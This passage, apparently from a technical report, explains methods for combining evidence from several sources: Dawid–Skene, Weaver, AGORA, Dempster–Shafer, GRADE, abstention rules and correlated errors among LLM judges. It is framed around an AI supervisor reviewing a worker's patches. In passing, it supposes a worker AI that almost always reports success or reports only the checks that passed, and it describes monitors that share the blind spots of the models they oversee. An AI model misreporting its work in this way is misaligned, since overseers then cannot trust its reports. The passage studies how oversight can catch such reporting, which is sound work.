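If the first judge agrees with the second on 74% of claims and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of the first judge's edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the edge is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

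However, judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often, so there are two solutions. To choose between them, the checker has to assume that most of its sources do better than chance.

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic general method in 1979. They wanted to estimate doctors' error rates from cases in which several of them had assessed the same patients and no true answer was available. The method goes as follows:

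1. Guess how likely each claim is to be true, for instance from the share of sources that support it.
2. Treat these guesses as if they were labels and estimate each source's error rates. A claim with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a true claim and 0.3 of a false one. Estimate the base rate in the same way.
3. Use the new error rates and Bayes' theorem to recalculate the probability of each claim.
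4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Each round makes the sources' observed answers at least as probable under the model as before. It doesn't necessarily bring the estimates closer to the truth. Suppose that three reviewers assess ten patches, and that B and C have misread the bug report in the same way:

| Number of patches | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
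| 3 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Sound |
| 3 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Faulty |
| 4 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Faulty |

Reviewer A is right every time, while B and C are right about only six of the ten patches. Each of the four disputed patches starts with a 0.67 probability of being sound, because two of the three reviewers accept it. This makes A look less accurate than the others, so A's rejections count for less in the next round. The probability rises to 0.87, then 0.98, then 0.999. In the end, the method rates A as 60% accurate and B and C as 100% accurate, the reverse of their true accuracies.

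More patches of the same kind would not help, because the method assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent and would keep treating the agreement between B and C as a sign of accuracy. But a few labels would help. If a person examined two of the disputed patches and found both faulty, that would show that the majority's record could not be as good as it looked. Disputed patches are the best place to look for this kind of mistake, though they are not a fair sample for measuring error rates.

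### Weighting weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models with a method called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver used 33 other models, called verifiers, to pick one. Some verifiers were language models prompted to judge an answer, and others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. The best and worst verifiers' success rates differed by 27 to 32 percentage points, depending on the set of questions.

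Weaver first rescales all the verifiers' scores to between 0 and 1 and converts them to "accept" or "reject", using a small labelled set to choose the cutoff. It then drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. For example, if between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, a verifier has to accept between 20% and 80% of them to stay in. For the remaining verifiers, Weaver searches for the error rates that best reproduce how often each pair agrees. Finally, it uses Bayes' theorem to combine their votes and chooses the answer most likely to be correct.

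Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. Choosing the most common answer gave 72.2%, and an unweighted average of ten leading reward models gave 69.1%. A perfect verifier would have scored 91.9%, because none of the 100 answers to the other questions was correct. Comparing Weaver with the 69.1% overstates the value of the weights, because that average used a different group of verifiers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the same verifiers for both methods, Weaver beat equal weighting by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

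Much of the benefit came from dropping verifiers that accepted too many or too few answers. In a separate test, removing them raised Weaver's average score from 79.4% to 85.2%. Almost all of this gain came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the score rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

Weaver needs few labels. It averaged 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions (about five to ten) and 87.5% with labels for 5%, and further labels added nothing. Logistic regression, which learns the weights directly from labelled cases, did much worse with so few. With labels for 1% of the questions, it scored 70.5% in mathematics, below the 78.0% from taking Llama's first answer.

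But Weaver depends on labels more than these figures show. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had already excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, which required the answers to those questions. Excluding these models also helped satisfy the assumption that most verifiers beat chance.

### The case for equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, contains the best-known argument against estimating weights. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which factors to consider and knowing whether each counts for or against a conclusion, but bad at combining them. In an "improper" model, people choose the factors, which are then added up with weights that nobody has optimised, such as equal ones. In tasks such as predicting graduate students' grades, equal weights did better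 than expert judges. On new cases, they often did about as well as weights fitted to past data, and sometimes better.

Estimated weights can do worse than equal ones because they partly reflect chance variation in the sample. Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, so a simple majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they get 9, 7 and 6 of ten labelled cases right, which is ordinary variation, their log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. The first judge then outweighs the other two combined and decides every case, so the panel's accuracy falls to 70%.

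A compromise is to start with equal weights and adjust them gradually as data comes in. Suppose an engineer adds ten imaginary cases to each judge's record and counts the judge as right in 73% of them, which is the panel's average accuracy. The weights become 1.49, 0.93 and 0.69. No judge can now outvote the other two, so the panel again decides by simple majority. As real cases accumulate, the imaginary ones have less effect on the weights.

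### When do estimated weights win?

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) calculates how many items it takes for estimated weights to work better than equal weights. The method, also called AGORA, is for judges who give ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5. It assumes that every item has a hidden quality. From the ratings alone, it estimates how sharply each judge's ratings rise with quality and how lenient the judge is. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between estimating the items and estimating the judges.

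In one of Ahn's examples, five judges' ratings have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with the true quality. The ideal weights give the best judge nearly five times as much influence as the worst. Yet the ideal combination accounts for 79.3% of the variation in quality, compared with 74.4% for a simple average. In simulations, estimated weights beat the average in 47% of samples of 25 items and in 96% of samples of 100.

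When the spread in the judges' reliability is fairly small, the potential gain is proportional to the square of the spread, and the number of items needed to realise that gain is inversely proportional to it. Halving the spread therefore cuts the potential gain to a quarter and quadruples the number of items needed.

Ahn also tested the methods on real models, drawing 100 random panels of five from a pool of ten. The table shows how well the combined ratings matched human ratings (as rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match), first with 50 items and then with the full set:

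| Method | Summaries (50 / 1,600) | Chat replies (50 / 360) | Translations (50 / 19,725) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| Average without the judge who agrees least with the rest | 0.538 / 0.562 | 0.719 / 0.710 | 0.452 / 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

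Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the simple average on all three tasks with 50 items, and better on all three with the full sets. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 probabilities for each judge because it ignores the order of the ratings, while AGORA estimates only five figures per judge for each quality it rates. In a simulated case with a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's method needed about 12 times as many items to reach the same accuracy. This disadvantage disappears when there are only two possible answers, such as accept and reject.

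The differences in the table are small, and leaving out the judge who agrees least with the others achieves a good part of the improvement. Leaving out that judge did slightly better than AGORA on 50 translations, but on chat replies it achieved less than a third of AGORA's gain over the average. Both methods rely on agreement among the judges, so neither can correct a bias they all share.

Weaver also has mixed results outside the tasks it was built for. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, tested it on 26 design tasks, such as furnishing a bedroom with matching nightstands or arranging the title on a book cover. For each task, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 short programs to check whether a layout met the description, and a person labelled about ten layouts. The researchers then compared four ways of combining the programs' votes.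 They also tried the same methods on the direct judgements of four language models:

| Votes combined | Equal weights | Logistic regression | Best single verifier | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, rooms | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Programs, posters | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Models reading layout data, rooms | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Models reading layout data, posters | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
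| Models viewing images, rooms | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Models viewing images, posters | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The scores are F1 scores, which are high only if a method accepts most of the good layouts and few bad ones. With the programs, Weaver had the best average score and won or tied on 18 of the 26 tasks. Equal weights did badly when most of the programs were too strict, because the majority then rejected good layouts. With the language models as judges, equal weights did at least as well as Weaver in all four comparisons. Four poor judges probably don't provide enough reliable agreement for Weaver to use.

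Weaver's usual filter was not enough even for the programs, so Zhang, Jones and colleagues added a stricter one, which used the labelled layouts to discard programs that performed badly. They describe this filter as part of Weaver, so some of Weaver's advantage over equal weights may come from discarding bad programs, as it did on the science questions.

The two methods that relied entirely on the ten labels were erratic. Logistic regression was the best method on 4 tasks and the worst on 9, while choosing the single best program was the best on 5 and the worst on 8. Using 50 labels did not reliably help.

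Taken together, these results suggest a different starting point for each situation:

| Situation | Starting point | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Few cases, and sources of similar quality | Equal weights | A bad source goes unnoticed |
| Few cases, and some sources clearly bad | Drop the bad sources and weight the rest equally | The filter removes a good source that disagrees with the rest |
| Many unlabelled cases, a few labels, and varied sources that mostly beat chance | Weights estimated from agreement | Shared errors look like accuracy |
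| Hundreds of labelled cases of each kind | Error rates counted directly | The labelled cases differ from new ones |

The supervisor in the running example would find it hard to do without labelled patches. It has only three sources, and one, the worker, almost always reports success. Agreement with the worker is very little evidence of the other two sources' accuracy, so the supervisor would need thousands of unlabelled patches to estimate the error rates from agreement alone. Even then, the estimates could be wrong if the worker's report followed the test results. A person who checked a few hundred past patches could measure all three sources directly.

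## What should a checker do when evidence is thin, missing or contradictory?

A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Before the supervisor in the running example read anything, it was 50% sure that the bug was fixed. After the passing tests, the reviewer's objection and the worker's report, it was 54% sure. These figures are close, but the first is based on no evidence and the second on strong evidence for each side. A supervisor that has read nothing should probably run the tests, but one that already has the results needs something else.

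### Keynes's weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised this problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He used "weight" to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, whereas Good later used "weight of evidence" in a different sense. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to Keynes's weight. He described the probability metaphorically as the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and the weight as their sum.

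Keynes gives the example of two urns. Half the balls in the first are white, while nobody knows the proportion in the second. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but it has more weight for the first. This difference matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose that every proportion is equally likely in the second urn, and that somebody draws a white ball from each urn and puts it back. The probability that the next ball is white stays at 1/2 for the first urn but rises to 2/3 for the second. After ten white balls in a row, it would be 11/12 for the second urn.

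Keynes denied that an argument with more weight is more likely to be right. A probability of 1/2 based on scant evidence is a correct measure of what that evidence supports. He also thought that people often cannot compare the weights of two arguments unless one includes all the evidence in the other and adds to it. He was unsure whether the idea of weight had much practical significance.

### Should weight affect the decision?

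Suppose a gambler has to bet on the colour of the next ball. The chance of winning is 1/2 with either urn, so weight makes no difference to the bet. But if the gambler may watch one draw first, the chance rises to 2/3 with the second urn and stays at 1/2 with the first. On this view, low weight is a reason to look for more evidence, but once the search ends, only the probability matters.

Good proved a general version in 1967. An agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. It can pick the best action given what it finds, and if no finding would change its choice, it has lost nothing. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

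Keynes could see no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. The same reasoning supplies one, which is to stop when the next check would take more effort than its expected benefit justifies. Suppose the supervisor has read nothing, the patch is equally likely to be good or bad, and either kind of wrong verdict is a loss of 1. Deciding at once has an expected loss of 0.5. If the supervisor runs the tests and follows them, it wrongly accepts 15% of all patches and wrongly rejects 2.5%, for an expected loss of 0.175. The tests are worth running if the effort, measured in the same units, is less than 0.325. Running the same tests again would not reduce the expected loss further. The calculation assumes that the supervisor knows how informative each check is and will use the result properly, which the distracted investigators in AuditBench did not.

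Other theorists want thin evidence to affect the decision itself. One approach replaces the single probability with a range, such as 0.1 to 0.9, and lets the checker act only if the whole range lies on one side of its threshold. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would move this range to between 0.69 and 0.99. But a checker that claims total ignorance, with a range from 0 to 1, may be unable to learn from the same evidence, because its odds run from zero to infinity and multiplying them by 20 leaves the range unchanged. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, warns that this problem, called inertia, can keep a reasoner from using reliable and relevant information.

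A checker can first ask whether it has enough of the evidence it could reasonably get, and then whether the probability meets its threshold. For example, a supervisor might refuse to accept any change to a payment system until the tests have run, however good the worker's record is. In *The Burdens of Proof* (2016), the legal scholar Dale Nance rejects the assumption that weight must be part of an overall judgement of how well supported a claim is. Asking the two questions separately seems the more practical way to use weight, because it needs no formula for balancing weight against probability.

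### An explicit share for ignorance

Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, puts the distinction into the numbers. A source divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of answers, and mass on the set of all answers stands for ignorance:

| Evidence about the patch | Fixed | Not fixed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
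| Plenty on both sides | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| One fairly good source in favour | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

Belief in an answer is the mass that supports it, and plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it. In the first row, the belief that the bug is fixed is 0 and the plausibility is 1. In the second row, they are 0.45 and 0.55. The gap between belief and plausibility is the share for ignorance. Sets are also useful when evidence narrows the answer without settling it. If a log shows that a fault is in either the parser or the database, a source can put mass on the pair without dividing it between them.

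The checker discounts a partly reliable source by multiplying its masses by its reliability and moving the remainder to ignorance. At a reliability of 0.5, the masses for the source in the last row would be 0.30 on "fixed" and 0.70 on "either".

Dempster's rule then combines two independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the answers that their two sets share. If the sets share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the total conflict, K, and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again.

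### Two doctors and a tumour

In 1979, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which the rule gives a startling answer. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a tumour. The second gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. The rule multiplies their figures as follows:

| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
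|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: meningitis (0.99)** | Conflict, 0.9801 | Conflict, 0.0099 |
| **First doctor: tumour (0.01)** | Conflict, 0.0099 | Tumour, 0.0001 |

K is 0.9999. The only mass left is the tumour's 0.0001, which the rule rescales to 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1. It therefore assigns certainty to a diagnosis that, as *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) points out, both doctors considered extremely unlikely. *DSmT*, which proposes an alternative theory, adds that the result is the same however small the doctors' figures for the tumour are. If each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a billion, the rule would still return certainty.

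Defenders of the rule reply that the fault lies in the inputs. By giving concussion no mass at all, the first doctor ruled it out completely, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are infallible, only a tumour is left. Bayes' theorem has the same property, since a likelihood of zero eliminates an answer whatever the other evidence. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) explains that the rule assumes fully reliable sources, and that an analyst who faces a conflict can discount the sources before combining them. Even slight discounting changes the result completely:

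| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

This is a good reply if the checker has some basis for the reliability figures, but choosing them only after seeing an absurd result amounts to choosing the verdict.

Other defenders say nobody should use the combined figures without first looking at K. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts this but objects that no theory determines in advance how much conflict is too much. Rolf Haenni's defence of the rule includes a version of the case in which the patient may have more than one disease, but *DSmT* objects that this solves a different problem. Another option is to skip the division by 1 − K and report the conflict directly. The doctors' reports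 would then yield 0.0001 for a tumour and 0.9999 for contradiction. The hospital would get no diagnosis, but it would learn that at least one of the doctors is badly wrong.

### AuditFlow

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *AUDITFLOW*, use a related method to combine the reports of AI auditors. Their system checks numbers in companies' financial filings, for instance whether the reported total assets equal the sum of their parts. Two "junior" auditors, both language models, investigate each number with the help of programs that do the arithmetic. If they disagree, a "senior" model sends them back for up to three more rounds. A fixed table then converts each report into masses:

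| Junior auditor's report | Violation | Consistent | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sign rule or calculation rule | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Broken rule about breakdowns (dimensional rule) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| No broken rule, reported value found | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| No broken rule, reported value not found | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The system multiplies the masses, removes the conflict and rescales the rest, as in Dempster's rule. It ignores the models' own statements of confidence. Besides the verdict, it produces a "trustworthiness score", which is 1 minus the mass that is still unresolved. Working through the formula for three pairs of reports shows what this score measures:

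| The two reports | Conflict (K) | Violation | Consistent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both find a broken calculation rule | 0 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Both find a broken dimensional rule | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| One finds a broken calculation rule, the other finds none | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Two auditors who contradict each other get a higher score than two who agree about a dimensional rule. The score measures how much mass the auditors have committed to either answer, even if they disagree on which one is right. Wang and colleagues state that the score is not a probability of being correct. A user who saw only "0.96" could easily mistake it for one, so a system of this kind should display K alongside the score.

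The system can also treat missing evidence as favourable. When a figure needed for a sum is absent from the filing, the calculation program skips that comparison. It returns "ok" if it found no violation in the comparisons it could make, and it has no separate result for "could not check". An auditor that relies on this will report no broken rule, and the table will assign 0.85 to "consistent" as long as the reported value was found. The citation checkers that treated a failed lookup as a missing record also took a failure to check as evidence, but as unfavourable evidence.

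The fusion step made little difference to accuracy. On a sample of 300 cases, removing it lowered the share of cases in which the system got both the reported and the expected value right from 83.3% to 80.7% with GPT-6.1-sol, and didn't change it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's two auditors ended up disagreeing on only 8 of the 1,000 cases in the full set, so the fusion step had little to reconcile. On the full set, the system with Sonnet scored 87.7%, while the checking programs alone scored 86.7%. Every case was a known violation, so the experiment can't show how often the system would flag a correct filing as a violation.

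### How medicine rates its evidence

Medical reviewers often face thin and conflicting evidence, and many of them use a system called GRADE. According to Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, more than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. Reviewers using GRADE give their best estimate of a treatment's effect and separately rate the certainty of that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Even an estimate of a large effect can be rated very low.

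Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies starts at low, because the patients who received the treatment may have differed from those who did not. Five factors can lower the rating. Each has a rough counterpart in code review:

| Factor | In medicine | For a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients or doctors knew who received the treatment | The worker wrote the tests for its own patch |
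| Inconsistency | Trials give different results | Tests pass on one machine and fail on another |
| Indirectness | The trials studied different patients | The tests exercise a similar function |
| Imprecision | There were few patients | Only one test reaches the changed code |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable trials stayed unpublished | The worker reports only the checks that passed |

Three factors can raise the rating of non-randomised studies: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and likely distortions that would have worked against the result. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, suggest considering raising the rating by one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if it changes the risk by a factor of five. Their example is a review that found 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death among babies who slept on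 their fronts, which would justify raising the rating by one level.

Under GRADE, reviewers decide whether to use weak studies at all, rather than simply giving them a smaller weight. If studies with a high risk of bias dominate, reviewers use all the studies and lower the certainty rating. If there is a fair amount of good evidence, they first compare its results with those of the weaker studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the better trials found that the treatment shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, and the worse ones found 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the better trials and left the certainty rating alone. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, the two groups of trials gave similar results (babies reached full feeding 4.2 and 3.5 days sooner), so the reviewers used them all. The reasoning is that a poorly designed study may still get the right answer, and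 agreement with good studies suggests that it did.

The rules on publication bias deal with evidence that a checker can't see. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 stayed unpublished and 11 appeared as if they were positive. A reader of the journals would therefore have seen 48 apparently positive results out of 51, when only about half the registered trials were positive. No way of weighting the published papers could have corrected this. A supervisor that sees only the test results a worker selected has the same problem, so it should ask for a list of every test the worker ran.

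GRADE still depends on judgement. Review teams differ on whether one, two or three serious flaws make a whole study unreliable, and Guyatt and colleagues think it may be impossible to settle the right number. But because reviewers give a reason for each change in the rating, readers can see which judgements they disagree with.

### The trouble with a single quality score

In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers add up a study's strengths and weaknesses into one number. They took 17 trials comparing two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in surgical patients. They used each of 25 published quality scales to divide the same trials into good and poor ones.

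With 6 of the scales, the newer form of heparin was significantly better than the standard form only in the trials rated poor. With 7 scales, it was significantly better only in the trials rated good, and with the remaining 12, the two groups gave similar results. A reviewer who trusted only the good trials could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about the drug by choosing a different scale.

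The total scores had no significant association with the size of the effect, but one flaw did. When the people assessing the outcome knew which treatment a patient had received, the trials exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average, although the margin of error was wide (1% to 57%). A total score can hide a flaw like this because points for unrelated strengths offset it. For the same reason, a supervisor shouldn't combine a source's track record, the relevance of its report and the completeness of its evidence into one "quality" figure.

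### When to abstain

Ratings tell a checker how far to trust its evidence, but it still has to decide whether to give a verdict at all. The engineer C. K. Chow solved a simple version of this problem in work published in 1957 and 1970, for machines that recognise printed characters. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining to answer costs d. Answering has an expected cost of 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer, so the machine should abstain when

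probability of the most likely answer < 1 − d

If sending a character to a human reader is a tenth as bad as misreading it, the machine should answer only when its answer is at least 90% likely to be correct.

For patches, the two kinds of error have different costs. As before, accepting a patch has an expected cost of c × (1 − p) and rejecting it has one of p. If escalating to a person costs d, the supervisor should reject if p is below d, accept if p is above 1 − d/c, and escalate in between. Here are the limits if d is 0.2, with the expected costs for the patch in the running example (p = 0.54):

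| | Equal costs | Prototype | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong acceptance (c) | 1 | 2.3 | 19 |
| Reject below | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accept above | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Expected cost of accepting this patch | 0.46 | 1.07 | 8.74 |
| Expected cost of rejecting it | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Cost of escalating it | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The supervisor should escalate this patch in all three cases. Without that option, it would have accepted the patch under equal costs and rejected it for the other two uses. Escalation stops being worthwhile when the person's time becomes too expensive, which happens when d reaches 0.70 for the prototype and 0.95 for the payment system. These are the original thresholds for accepting a patch, because accepting and rejecting cost the same there.

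The table assumes the person is always right. If the person can make mistakes, d must include the expected loss from them. The rule also relies on accurate probabilities. An overconfident supervisor will escalate too few cases, and it will be least likely to escalate those where its confidence is furthest from the truth.

Chow's rule treats a probability of 0.5 the same whether it comes from balanced evidence or from none. A supervisor that can gather more evidence has a fourth option besides accepting, rejecting and escalating. Suppose it has no evidence yet, every wrong verdict carries a loss of 1, and escalating carries a loss of 0.2. If it runs the tests first, it can reject the patches that fail and escalate the ones that pass, which lowers the expected loss from 0.2 to 0.15. The tests are therefore worth running only if they add a loss of less than 0.05, compared with 0.325 when the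 supervisor could not escalate.

### How AI checkers handle these cases

AI fact-checkers have had great difficulty with insufficient and conflicting evidence. In the second AVeriTeC shared task, a 2025 competition, a correct verdict counted only if an AI judge compared the system's evidence with the annotators' and scored it above a set level (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). A system therefore couldn't earn credit by answering "not enough evidence" whenever its search failed.

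A later competition used claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports that every system scored close to zero both on claims with insufficient evidence and on those with conflicting evidence. This includes the systems from the two best teams, which were far ahead of the rest on the most common types of claim.

A system can score near zero even if it sometimes chose the right label when the score also depends on the evidence, as in AVeriTeC. Some of the failures may therefore come from the search. But poor searching can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in Xu's experiment were given conflicting evidence and still often picked a side. Checkers also make the opposite mistake, as when Pavlíček and colleagues' system abstained on 33 claims for which its judge had complete evidence. Making a checker more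 or less cautious overall can't fix both faults, because either change would make one of them worse.

*AVeriTeC* (2023) introduced the label for conflicting evidence, which covers both sources that disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. In the second case, a checker may be completely sure that a politician quoted a correct figure and left out the one that matters, so a rule that abstains when confidence is low would miss the omission. The checker has to look for missing context as a separate step and be able to report it as a finding.

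## What happens when several sources share the same error?

Suppose a second reviewer looks at the patch from the running example and also flags a defect. If the second reviewer worked independently, this objection has the same likelihood ratio as the first, 0.33, and the probability that the bug is fixed falls from 0.54 to 0.28. But if the second reviewer only read the first reviewer's comment and repeated it, the objection adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.54. A list of findings would look the same in both cases, but if both kinds of error are equally bad, the supervisor should reject the patch in the first case and accept it in the second.

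### Dependence given the truth

Adding up log likelihood ratios gives the wrong total when the sources are dependent given the truth. The two reviewers are dependent in this way if one's mistake makes the other's more likely among sound patches alone or among faulty patches alone.

Dependence is usually partial. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time and otherwise judges independently, with the same error rates. When the first reviewer objects, the second also objects to 60% of sound patches (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) and 80% of faulty ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). The second objection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and the probability of a fix falls only to 0.47. If the second reviewer doesn't object, the ratio is 2, the same as for an independent reviewer, because a reviewer who disagrees can't have been copying. The probability then rises to 0.70.

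Jurors who never communicate can still share an error if they have all seen the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe that evidence, rather than the truth, as the latest common cause of the votes. Adding jurors can help the panel interpret the evidence but can't correct the evidence itself. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, add that the meaning of "independent" in a given case depends on the whole network of causes behind the opinions.

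AI reviewers may make the same error because they share a misleading bug report, a retrieved document or training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. Some shared origins are hard to see from outside. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A supervisor built on a model similar to the worker's may therefore miss the same errors as the worker and rate its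 work too highly.

For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact effect. If the checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and their errors have correlation r, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Each reviewer in the running example misses 40% of faulty patches. If their errors are independent, both miss 16%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both miss 25%, and if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, both miss 40%.

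### The effective number of votes

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. A simple version of that number comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging divides the variance by only

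effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never passes it:

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

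The number of effective votes doesn't determine how often a majority will be right. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors, so the formula gives three effective votes. If the number of mistaken judges is always odd (one or three, with the four possible patterns equally likely), the majority is right 75% of the time. If it is always even (none or two, again with the four patterns equally likely), the majority is right only 25% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves more generally that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together.

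### Kohli's panel of nine

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much information a panel of nine language models provides. The models came from seven families, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They judged 1,000 items from each of three collections in which 100 people had labelled every item, and the majority label counted as correct. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli also used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

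To predict how well independent judges would do, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error patterns as the real ones, but drew each vote separately. For the three collections with human labels, he also allowed for some items being harder than others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
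| Actual accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The panel's lead over the best judge on MNLI is within the margin of error, and on the other three sets the best judge clearly beat the panel. However, a user would need labelled cases to identify the best judge. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate.

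Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. The nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on about 9.1% of them, so the odds that a unanimous verdict was right were about 10 to 1. For independent judges of the same quality, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong, and the odds would be about 5,000 to 1.

Better weighting hardly helped. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%, and Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7%. Across all four sets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual and the predicted accuracy. Weights based on the correlations closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

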